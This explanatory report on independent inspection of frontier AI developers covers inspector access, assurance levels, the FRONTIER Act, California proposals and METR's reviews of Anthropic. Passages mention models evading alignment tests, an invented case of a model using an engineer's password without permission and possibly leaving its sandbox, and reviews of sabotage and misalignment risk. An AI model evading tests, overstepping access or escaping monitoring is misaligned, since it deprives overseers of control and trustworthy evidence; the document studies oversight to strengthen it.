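If the body can afford only one of them, the auditor is the safer choice for checking whether managers followed their own approval procedure. The researcher is the better choice for an adequacy assessment, which requires understanding the tests. The researcher is probably also the better person to train as a future lead inspector, because the NRC's trainees learn the basics of inspection in several months, whereas it usually takes years of practice to become a good judge of training code. An AI model could explain the code to the auditor, often correctly, but she would have no way to notice its mistakes,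 and the model might come from the company she was inspecting.

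## Access to the company's systems, records and staff

The auditor and the researcher checking the biological-weapons test could open its code, but many evaluators lack that kind of access. Even an independent, skilled inspector cannot do the job without seeing the evidence.

An inspectorate's access depends on what it may see, when it may look, how much notice it must give, and who may refuse. Generous terms on one of these can make it easy to overlook strict terms on another. An inspector might have the right to read the record of every release decision, but only after requesting each file by name and waiting three weeks while the company puts its files in order. Another might be allowed to enter any office on any day but not to open a laptop there.

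So far, evaluators have mostly had access by invitation, which a developer can narrow or withdraw. The risk of losing access may discourage evaluators from asking for more. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

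### Why a finding is no stronger than the access behind it

Limited access matters most when an inspector finds no problems. If she reports no unsafe releases, she has ruled them out only in the records she read, and readers have to assume that the other records are similar. Limited access matters less when she finds a problem, such as a flaw in a sandbox, because the flaw is real even if she saw little else.

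Suppose a developer made 200 release decisions in a year and skipped a required test in six of them. An inspector who reads 20 records chosen at random has a 47 percent chance of finding at least one of the six. If she reads 60, the chance rises to 89 percent. But if the company chooses the records and wants to hide the six, it can show her only the other 194, and she will find none of the six however many she reads. The inspector therefore needs the right to choose the records herself.

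The same problem affects tests of models. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly reports that a developer's best-known product is well controlled but misses a riskier model elsewhere in the company. They also want auditors to test versions of a model without its safeguards, because tests of the protected version don't show what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

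Under one proposal, an AI auditor would draw an adverse inference when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, treating the refusal as a reason to doubt the company's safety claims. Financial auditors may do the same, and they do not sign a clean opinion if they cannot see the bank statements.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At higher levels, auditors have more access, spend more time on the audit and rely less on what the company tells them.

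| Level | Access | Duration and scope | Could detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months, one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, decision records, interviews | Months, one or more systems and wider company practice | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs, long-running concealment, faults outside the sample |
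| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data, relevant staff and safety-related messages | Several years, the whole company | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, compromised monitoring tools or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced visits | Continuous, the whole company | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

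An AAL-1 auditor might report that they tested a model for three weeks and found no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors would rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They would still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

AAL-3 auditors could examine anything and would watch major decisions as managers made them. They would also track how the company used its computing hardware (compute accounting) to find undisclosed training runs. Someone other than the developer would have to pay them. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant to satisfy even someone who expects the company to cheat. It might apply, for example, if the United States and China agreed on safety standards and each wanted proof that the other was complying. Several independently chosen teams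 would inspect the company, take some of its chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who revealed undeclared computing power.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These might be companies that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best available. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two higher levels several million dollars a year.

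AAL-2 is a sensible target for voluntary audits, but it may be too low for compulsory ones. A developer that could be penalised over a bad report has more reason to hide things, and audits at the two lowest levels are poor at detecting this. Brundage and colleagues accept that strong incentives to cut corners may justify a higher level. Cost is a weak objection for the biggest companies. The FRONTIER Act's "very large" developers have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so an audit costing $5 million a year would add at most 0.15 percent to that spending. The main obstacle is that compute accounting is still technically hard to do well.

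### What the FRONTIER Act would let inspectors see

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give compliance auditors and IVOs "timely" access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. This would cover whatever is "reasonably necessary" for their work, which should include training code, managers' emails and the engineer who ran a test.

The bill does not name anyone who could quickly settle a dispute over what is reasonably necessary. If a developer refused an IVO's request, the IVO could refer the matter to the US attorney general, who could ask a court for an order and a penalty. That could take longer than the six months the IVO has to report. Brundage and colleagues call for rapid, independent mediation of such disputes. An official who could rule within a week would probably improve access more than defining it more broadly would.

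Developers could also impose security rules that barred a compliance auditor from copying documents, taking notes or removing anything, and that required her to do all her reading on the premises. The researcher in the earlier example could not prove which version of the test code she had read because she had kept no copy, and under the bill the developer could have forbidden her to keep one.

An inspector can calculate and record a file's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and leave the file with the company. If the company later produces a different version, that version's hash will not match the recorded one. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, so the company would have little reason to object to the inspector recording it.

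The rules an IVO would have to follow must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. This gives IVOs more freedom than compliance auditors, whose clause also lets developers protect cybersecurity, national security and public safety. Leaving out those grounds may give IVOs too much freedom. For example, if a model without safeguards wrote instructions for growing a dangerous virus, those instructions would be unlikely to be the developer's trade secret. Read literally, the clause would not let the developer stop an IVO from removing them from its premises, though the Under Secretary could fix this in regulations.

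An IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on its scope, access or information. Unless the developer redacted that passage, readers could then tell whether the IVO had examined the developer's internal models and found nothing wrong, or had never seen them. A compliance auditor would have to describe the information it reviewed but would have no explicit duty to report what it could not see.

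### Entering without warning

A British workplace-safety inspector can enter a factory at any reasonable time without an appointment, and at any hour if she thinks there may be danger. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also lets her take samples, copy records and require people to answer questions. A manager may sit in on an interview only if the employee nominates him or the inspector allows it. The FRONTIER Act would give inspectors access to staff but does not specify whether a company lawyer may attend interviews.

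The bill would not allow unannounced visits. An IVO would get access "upon request", so the developer would always learn what the IVO wants to see before the IVO sees it. Government officials could read an IVO's supporting materials but would have no right under the bill to enter a developer's offices.

The US Constitution would limit an American inspectorate's power of entry. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. They don't have to suspect a crime to get one, and a judge can issue it without telling the company. The courts exempt a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing, but have not exempted AI. Congress could reduce the problem by licensing developers and making consent to inspection a condition of the licence.

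Unannounced inspections also depend on nobody warning the staff being inspected. After an explosion killed 29 men at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia in 2010, federal investigators found that mine staff had routinely alerted crews underground when inspectors arrived. The crews could then fix or hide hazards before the inspectors reached them.

An unannounced visit to an AI developer at three in the morning could show whether anyone was responding to alarms from the systems that monitor internal models. It would reveal less about most other things, because the evidence is stored on computers, where staff can change it in seconds. For these, inspectors would do better with permanent read access to tamper-evident logs. They could then make unannounced inspections remotely every day, as long as the company could not see what they were searching for.

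### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and extended the practice to every operating plant after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It has usually kept at least two at each site. Federal rules require the operator to give them an office and the same immediate access to the plant that regular employees have. Plant staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

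A resident inspector typically starts the day in the control room, where she reads the overnight logs and talks to the operators. She attends the plant's morning meeting and looks through the problems workers have newly reported. She then walks round the plant, checks that valves and switches are in the right positions, and watches staff test or repair safety equipment. She does some inspections at night or at weekends. If something goes wrong, she can go and look at once instead of waiting for the operator's account.

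She also eats in the same canteen as the people she inspects, and may come to trust them too much. The NRC limits a resident to seven years at one site and bars her from owning shares in the companies that run the plants. Managers from its regional office visit to watch residents at work, and specialists based elsewhere carry out other inspections at the plant. The operator has no say in choosing or replacing residents.

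Resident inspectors can still miss a serious fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the pressure. The damage had developed over several years while the NRC had residents at the plant. Filters inside the reactor building had repeatedly clogged with rust, but neither the operator nor the NRC had worked out why. The residents had access to much of the evidence, so more access alone would not have solved the problem.

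A resident inspector at a frontier developer could follow a similar routine. She would read the overnight alarms about internal models, attend release meetings, check which models had gained new permissions, and watch some of the safety tests. At the invented developer, where internal use went unmonitored for four months, she could have noticed the lack of monitoring in the first week.

Seven years would probably be too long for a resident inspector to stay at a company that can offer her several times her salary. But she might need months to learn the developer's systems, so replacing her every year would waste much of what she had learned. If two residents each served four years, starting two years apart, one of them would normally have been there for at least two years.

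Copying the NRC's use of resident inspectors without its safeguards would be risky. A private verifier would have two reasons to be lenient if it worked in a developer's offices all year and needed that developer to renew its contract. It is therefore more important that someone other than the developer chooses the inspectors when they are permanently on site.

### California's proposal for verifiers on site

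California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026) asked for advice on placing IVOs at large frontier developers but did not require any developer to host one. It referred only to "periodic audits and evaluations", so an IVO might, for example, visit for two weeks each spring, whereas a resident inspector at a nuclear plant is there all year.

The Government Operations Agency responded in November with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It recommends mandatory independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the plan, licensed IVOs would carry out ongoing assessments, have "sufficient access to the models" and give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes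 emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

An IVO could test a model thoroughly through an API and still learn nothing about how the company's managers decide whether to release it. If California wants verifiers to check those decisions too, the legislation will have to mention records, staff and internal systems, as the federal bill does.

Two other recommendations that CalMatters lists would also improve access. Under one, state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, who could then press for a missing file without worrying about losing their next contract. The other would extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, who could tell inspectors about records the company had not mentioned.

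None of this is law yet. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return on 7 December. Newsom also plans another executive order that would let agencies start work on the new rules before the legislature passes them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*).

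If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its July preemption clause, California could not introduce a rule requiring developers to give outside assessors access to models, training data or source code.

### Inspectors as a security risk

Every inspector is another person who could leak a developer's secrets or have them stolen by a spy. Brundage and colleagues take this risk seriously, and add that auditors who work for several developers could carry secrets from one to another and that export controls may prevent some foreign nationals from seeing certain material.

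The risk depends on whether inspectors can copy material or only read it. Suppose 2,000 employees can read a developer's internal safety documents. Adding six inspectors who have passed the same background checks would increase that number by 0.3 percent. But if only 20 employees can copy the model weights, letting the six inspectors copy them too would increase the number by 30 percent. Inspectors should therefore be able to read widely but copy very little. They rarely need their own copy of the weights, because they can test a model and study its inner workings on the company's machines.

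Other industries have ways to share secrets safely. Companies considering a merger often put sensitive files in a "clean room", an isolated space that only a few named people may enter. An inspecting body can also divide the work so that no inspector sees everything. A newer method uses secure enclaves, sealed areas inside a computer chip, to run an evaluator's tests on a company's model without revealing the tests to the company or the model to the evaluator. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

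Some security measures weaken inspections. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors monitored company devices, but they also want to stop developers from observing the auditors' tests. A developer that monitors an inspector's laptop can see which files she opens and guess what she suspects. One solution is to send the monitoring records to a separate security team that answers to the inspectorate. The developer would receive an alert only if she tried to copy something forbidden.

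A developer might also use security as an excuse to keep inspectors away from embarrassing material. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants get the same access as plant employees and follow the same security and safety procedures, which suggests a fair test. If a developer's engineers may take notes on a document, an inspector should be allowed to as well, unless the developer can persuade an independent official that she poses a greater risk. The developer could easily justify checking what she takes out of the building, because her next inspection may be at a competitor.

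Inspectors can also make a company more secure. If an inspector finds that 300 people can copy the model weights when only 20 need to, and the company revokes access for the other 280, she will have reduced the risk of theft by far more than her presence increased it.

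## What makes an inspection report reliable

An inspector with full access can still write a report that nobody should rely on. She might read every release record and conclude only that the company's controls are "generally sound", without explaining what she counted as sound or how many records fell short. People who were not in the building need better reasons to believe her. A reliable report passes four tests:

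- The findings follow from the evidence.
- Another qualified inspector with the same evidence would reach the same findings.
- The report states its limits, such as systems that the inspectors could not examine.
- A reader can act on it, because it explains what is wrong, how serious the problem is and who could fix it.

A report can pass all four tests and still be false. If a company forged its logs well enough to fool any competent inspector, the findings would follow from the evidence and a second inspector would confirm them. The third test gives some protection, because the inspectors should state in the report that they assumed the logs were genuine.

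Redwood Research argues that a clean result from a developer's alignment tests is evidence of safety only if the tests reliably detect misalignment, and a capable model may be able to evade them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned, and the tests never flag an aligned model by mistake. If they catch 95 percent of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment to about 0.6 percent. If they catch only half, it lowers the chance to about 5 percent. A reader who is given only the clean result can't tell which case applies. Inspectors should estimate how often their tests miss a fault, for instance by planting known faults in a practice model and counting how many the tests find.

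### The four elements of a finding

The US Government Accountability Office's *Government Auditing Standards* (the Yellow Book) divide an audit finding into four elements. The criteria are what should be the case under a law, contract or policy. The condition is what the auditors found. The cause is why the two differ, and the effect is the harm that the difference has done or could do. Auditors don't always need all four. If the only question is whether a company followed a rule, the criteria and the condition may be enough.

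Suppose that inspectors at an invented developer find that staff are slow to look at alerts about the company's internal models. A vague report would advise the company to "strengthen oversight of internal AI use". No manager could disagree with that, and none could tell when she had done it. In the Yellow Book's form, the finding might read:

- Criteria: The company's safety framework requires a staff member to review every high-severity alert about an internal model within 24 hours.
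- Condition: The monitoring system raised 412 such alerts between 1 March and 31 May. We drew 100 at random. Staff had reviewed 63 of them on time and 22 late, and by 14 June nobody had looked at the other 15.
- Cause: The four people who review alerts work only on weekdays. Of the 37 late or missed alerts, 31 arrived between Friday evening and Monday morning.
- Effect: A model that tried to leave its sandbox on a Friday night could continue until Monday. Two of the 15 unread alerts concerned a model that had used an engineer's password without permission. We found no damage from either.

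This version passes the fourth test. The manager knows that she needs weekend staff, and next year's inspectors can sample another 100 alerts to see whether staff are missing fewer. Because the sample was random, a reader can also estimate that staff missed about 60 of all 412 alerts.

Inspectors can easily get the cause wrong. The weekend pattern suggests that the company has too few staff, but the reviewers may have learned to ignore alerts because 95 in every 100 were false alarms. In that case, a weekend rota would only add more people who ignore alerts. The inspectors could find out by counting how many alerts turned out to be real and asking the reviewers how they decide which to open.

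In an adequacy assessment, the problem is often with the criteria instead. If the framework set no deadline for reviewing alerts, the inspectors would have nothing to compare the delays with. They could still write that, in their judgment, 24 hours is the longest acceptable delay, and explain why. Readers could then see which part of the finding was the inspectors' own opinion. A reader who thought a 24-hour limit was far too long could reject the criteria and still use the condition.

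The Yellow Book also requires auditors to keep records that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand the evidence and the conclusions. A second auditor can then check the work, though she may still disagree with it.

### Would another inspector agree?

*Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017) reports a test by Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate. Ofsted sent two of its inspectors to each of 24 primary schools on the same day. All the schools were already rated "good", and the visits were short inspections, in which an inspector decides whether the school is still good or needs a full inspection. The two inspectors decided separately and agreed at 22 of the 24 schools, or 92 percent.

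That is a good result, but 24 schools is a small sample, and the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 99 percent. Some agreement would also happen by chance. If two inspectors each passed 70 percent of schools at random, they would agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The inspectors in the study knew they were being studied, which may have made them more careful. And two people with the same training can agree because they overlook the same things, so agreement is only weak evidence that either was right.

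An inspection of a frontier developer would also involve many judgments rather than one. If a report contains ten separate yes-or-no findings, and two inspectors have a 92 percent chance of agreeing on each, the chance that they agree on all ten is only about 43 percent. Even inspectors as consistent as Ofsted's would usually disagree on at least one finding.

The order and timing of inspections can also change the results. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed about 12,000 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in parts of three American states. After allowing for differences between inspectors and between the places inspected, they found that inspectors recorded about 3 percent fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, and about 5 percent fewer when a visit threatened to make them finish later than usual. Inspectors also recorded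 more violations when the previous place they visited was in bad condition, probably because it had made them more alert.

The schedules were not random, so some of these differences may have other causes. But it is hard to think of an explanation for the effect of a late finish other than inspectors leaving violations unrecorded because they want to go home. The effects are small for any one restaurant, but across a whole inspectorate they add up to many unrecorded violations, which nobody could detect by reading a single report.

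#### Small teams and unfamiliar risks

Ofsted's inspectors shared a handbook and long experience of the same kind of institution. A team of six examining a frontier developer has neither, and may be the first to judge whether a particular kind of monitoring is good enough. Its members would probably agree less often than Ofsted's inspectors did, though nobody has run the same experiment on AI inspectors.

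An inspectorate could test the reliability of its reports cheaply by copying Ofsted's design. Two specialists would get the same logs, test results and interview notes, and write down their findings separately before talking to each other. If they disagree, the report should record both views and explain why they differ. A single agreed conclusion would hide the disagreement, and readers should worry more about a safeguard that one specialist thought inadequate than about one that satisfied both. If the team has only one virologist, it could send the biological evidence to an outside virologist as well.

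The restaurant results don't show how much fatigue affects a six-week inspection of an AI company, but they suggest some precautions. A team should decide its minimum set of tests before it arrives, so that it can't quietly drop some in the last week. It should examine the most dangerous systems early. If a team goes straight from a careless developer to a careful one, someone who took no part in the first inspection should read the second report, because the team may have become unusually strict.

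### What the law would require in a report

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, lists the contents of the yearly compliance audit separately from those of the assessments by IVOs, the licensed private inspectors. The table compares both lists with summaries of Illinois's SB 315 (by DLA Piper) and California's AB 1405 (on Mondaq). A dash means the list or summary does not include the item.

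| Content | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main conclusion | Whether the developer substantially complied with its framework | Whether the framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate | Whether the developer complied with the law's rules on frameworks | Whether the company followed its internal safety standards |
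| Method | Method and kind of information reviewed | Scope, period, materials and methods | – | Scope, objectives and supporting documents |
| Faults | Material deviations and the reasons for them | Any failure, deficiency or material weakness | Any lack of compliance | Deficiencies |
| Remedies | Recommendations | Corrective actions | Recommendations | Remediation measures |
| Limits of the work | – | Yes | – | Yes |
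| Conflicts of interest | Any conflicts, and how the auditor manages them | Certificate that the IVO has none | – | – |
| Signature | Lead auditor certifies the results | Lead assessor certifies accuracy, competence, independence and compliance with the regulations | – | Signed and dated statement |

The IVO's report comes closest to passing the four tests. The lead assessor has to certify that it is accurate and leaves out nothing material, whereas a compliance auditor certifies only "the results of the audit". An IVO that knew about the unread alerts could therefore not omit them and still sign honestly.

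Both of the bill's reports would include something like the condition, and the compliance audit must also explain each deviation, which is close to giving the cause. Neither report is required to state the effect. Without it, a reader may not be able to tell whether a finding is as minor as a missing signature or as serious as a missing safeguard.

The bill does not define the word "substantially" in the first row. The developer from the previous section skipped a required test in six of 200 release decisions, so it followed its rule 97 percent of the time. If the six were minor updates to a small model, most auditors would call that substantial compliance. If they were the company's six most powerful models, the percentage would be the same, but the company would have skipped the test where it mattered most. An auditor should therefore report which cases failed as well as how many, and explain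 what she would have counted as a substantial failure. Otherwise two auditors could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the developer substantially complied, which is the only finding most readers will look up.

Evaluators have started to write their own standards. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group whose members include METR and Transluce, published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. A reader who knows that an evaluator met AEF-1 can rule out some of the worst arrangements, such as a secret contract that lets the developer rewrite the results. But the standard covers the terms on which evaluators work, so two evaluators could meet it in full and still draw different conclusions from the same test.

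### Who may redact, and who sees the full text

A full report on a frontier developer may contain material that the public should not have. For example, if the company published the invented finding about alerts before hiring weekend staff, thieves would learn that the weekend was a good time to strike.

In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer redacts the report and publishes it. Both would let the developer remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and both require it to describe what kind of material it removed and why. In Illinois, it only has to describe a redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The FRONTIER Act also allows redactions to protect the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". That could cover almost any finding about a weak safeguard, which is what most readers would want to see.

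Neither scheme makes redactions expire, and a time limit on them would help. The developer could withhold the details of the weekend gap until it had closed the gap, and then publish them.

The rules on the unredacted text differ much more. An IVO would send its full report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not remove anything before the government read it. The US attorney general could see the full report and the supporting material on request. In Illinois, officials receive only the redacted version and, according to DLA Piper, have no explicit right to the rest.

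The federal bill contradicts itself on compliance audits. One clause entitles the Under Secretary and the attorney general to see the redacted audit report, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted copy. Congress should resolve this before passing the bill, because a government that sees only the redacted report cannot judge whether the developer redacted it honestly.

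#### Settling disputes

Under the bill, the Under Secretary, the attorney general or a participating state attorney general could challenge a redaction in an IVO's report as too broad. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and could read the full text in private. The bill does not specify what happens next, but a developer that kept an improper redaction would presumably breach its duty to publish, for which a court could fine it up to $1 million a day. There is no such procedure for compliance audits, and DLA Piper mentions none in Illinois.

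Journalists and researchers could not start a dispute over redactions. They also could not get the full report through a freedom-of-information request, because the bill exempts IVO reports and their supporting material. The IVO knows best what was redacted, but it is also not among those who may request a review. It could, however, refer an improper redaction to the attorney general as a violation.

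An inspecting body can also help readers by publishing its opinion of the redactions. METR (2025) did so when it reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage its work. METR had seen the removed material, and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. In its review of a later sabotage report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used four criteria: how much the company had removed, what reason it gave, whether the benefit of secrecy outweighed the loss to readers, and whether the missing text was material to the conclusion. The last is the most useful to an outsider, who can accept heavy redaction if someone trustworthy has confirmed that the conclusion would stand without the missing text.

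#### What the developer need not publish

Under the bill, an IVO that learns that an earlier clean finding no longer holds must report this to the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days. But the developer's duty to publish covers only the regular assessment reports, so the public could go on reading a favourable report for months after the IVO had withdrawn its main conclusion.

The second gap is that the bill does not require the inspecting body to write or approve the "high-level summary" that a developer must publish with each report. Far more people will read the summary than the report. A developer could summarise the hypothetical finding as "the auditors confirmed that staff review most high-severity alerts within a day". That would be true, because the figure is 63 percent, but it would give nearly every reader the wrong impression.

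### METR's reports on Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are the best available examples of such reports. METR does not accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it model access and usage credits, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

#### The October review of misalignment risk

In August, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), part of which argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

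The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but for a different reason. They thought the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reason the risk is low matters to anyone who has to act on the review, because limited ability no longer offers protection once the next model is more capable.

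Jurkovic and colleagues state the limits of their review. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, didn't test the models or inspect the monitoring system, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, distinguishes between assessors who generate facts and assessors who analyse other people's evidence. This review was almost purely analysis. It could expose a bad argument, but if Anthropic had reported a wrong number, METR would probably have repeated it.

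Anthropic had the right to redact or veto METR's review. It did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change while the company was reading the draft. But when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it has allowed. If a developer blocked its worst reviews, the rest would look reassuring even if each one was honest. This review was critical and was still published, which is some evidence that Anthropic does not use its veto that way. A better safeguard is a contract that lets the inspecting body announce that a review exists and that the company has blocked it.

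Some examples in the internal version of Anthropic's report made Jurkovic and colleagues think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who had only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way to discover the mistake.

#### The November assessment of research speed

In the second and larger case, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because sudden progress could produce dangerous abilities before anyone is prepared for them. Anthropic gave the METR staff data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with its employees.

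METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One input to the estimate was an index of benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

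Anthropic had no veto this time, but it could redact any non-public information. It did not redact METR's main conclusions about risk, but it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

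Even without private data, a public reader can check that the overall estimate of about two fits the index's 1.9. She can also see why METR thinks the estimate may be too high or too low. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate real progress, while further automation of research could mean that METR has underestimated it. She can also see that METR handled weak evidence sensibly. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave this little weight because people had answered with little thought, and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's speed.

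She has to take other conclusions on trust. METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the current speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Neither she nor any rival researcher can redo those calculations without Anthropic's internal figures. The speed-up estimate of 1.9 also depends partly on models that only Anthropic has. An earlier Anthropic document put the speed-up at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's number is higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

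A second inspector might also have reached different conclusions. METR explains that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Most but not all of the METR staff on the project agreed with the estimate of a doubling. METR's understanding of what might slow progress also changed several times as it learned more. The wide range of 1.3 to 3 accounts for some of this doubt, but the report leaves the public relying on METR's judgment far more than METR considers ideal.

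Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering", which he does not mean as an insult, for cases where an assessor withholds private facts and shares only a conclusion based on them, such as that things look fine. The term does not cover reporting a plain fact that readers cannot verify, such as the number of unread alerts. The distinction matters for reliability because a false statement of fact is a lie that a leaked document could expose, while a poor judgment from hidden facts might never come to light, even if everyone involved was honest.

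#### Were the redactions justified?

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the material is commercially sensitive and that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

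The second argument is serious, because if METR is right that rapid acceleration is dangerous, a recipe for it is dangerous too. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which motive was behind any particular one. The FRONTIER Act would probably not have forced a different result, since it permits redactions to protect either trade secrets or public safety.

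A second evaluator, or a government office with the right expertise, could check the evidence without making it public. It would read what METR read, under the same duty of confidentiality, and publish only whether it reached the same conclusions and where it differed. That would test the finding the way Ofsted tested its inspectors, without giving rivals details they could copy. It would also add another organisation that could leak the evidence, but the risk seems worth taking for a conclusion this important.

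#### The factor of two

The clearest warning about public versions comes from another part of Anthropic's August report, on the risks of automated research. The public text said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

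"Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97 but also of 1.2, so a reader who knew only the public sentence could not tell how close the company was to 2. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

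Redaction rules would not have caught this, because softening a sentence leaves no black bar and requires no justification. Catching it took an outsider who had read both versions. In May, METR had shown another way to keep a record of changes when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Its first review found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned revisions, and METR published the original review beside an updated one, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed.

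An inspectorate could apply both lessons by requiring the lead inspector to read the public version and the company's summary before publication. She would then sign a statement that neither gives a materially different impression from the full report. If she refused to sign, the company could still publish, but it would have to print her reasons on the first page.

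## The inspected company's right of reply

Inspected companies usually want to answer a report before anyone else reads it, often with good reason. Inspectors make mistakes, and a company's engineers know its systems better than any inspector does. But a company that can comment on a draft can also try to weaken it, or delay it until it no longer matters.

### Five kinds of reply

"Right of reply" can mean at least five things. In the earlier example of an invented developer, inspectors sampled 100 serious alerts about internal models and found that staff had reviewed 63 on time, 22 late and 15 not at all. The company might respond in any of these ways:

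- Factual check: it reads a draft and points out that six of the 15 unread alerts were drills that its own security team had set off.
- Comment on the judgment: it accepts the numbers but argues that the delays were not serious, because the models concerned had no internet access.
- Published comment: the inspectors print that argument in their report, where readers can weigh it.
- Promise of corrective action: it undertakes to hire weekend staff by 1 September.
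- Appeal: it asks someone other than the inspectors to overturn the finding.

Companies often present a disagreement about judgment as a factual error, for instance by objecting that the word "inadequate" is inaccurate. Inspectors can distinguish the two by asking whether a document could settle the matter. The security team's records would show whether the six alerts were drills, and if they were, the inspectors must change the number. No record can show how serious a delay was, so the inspectors may listen to the company's argument and leave the finding as it is.

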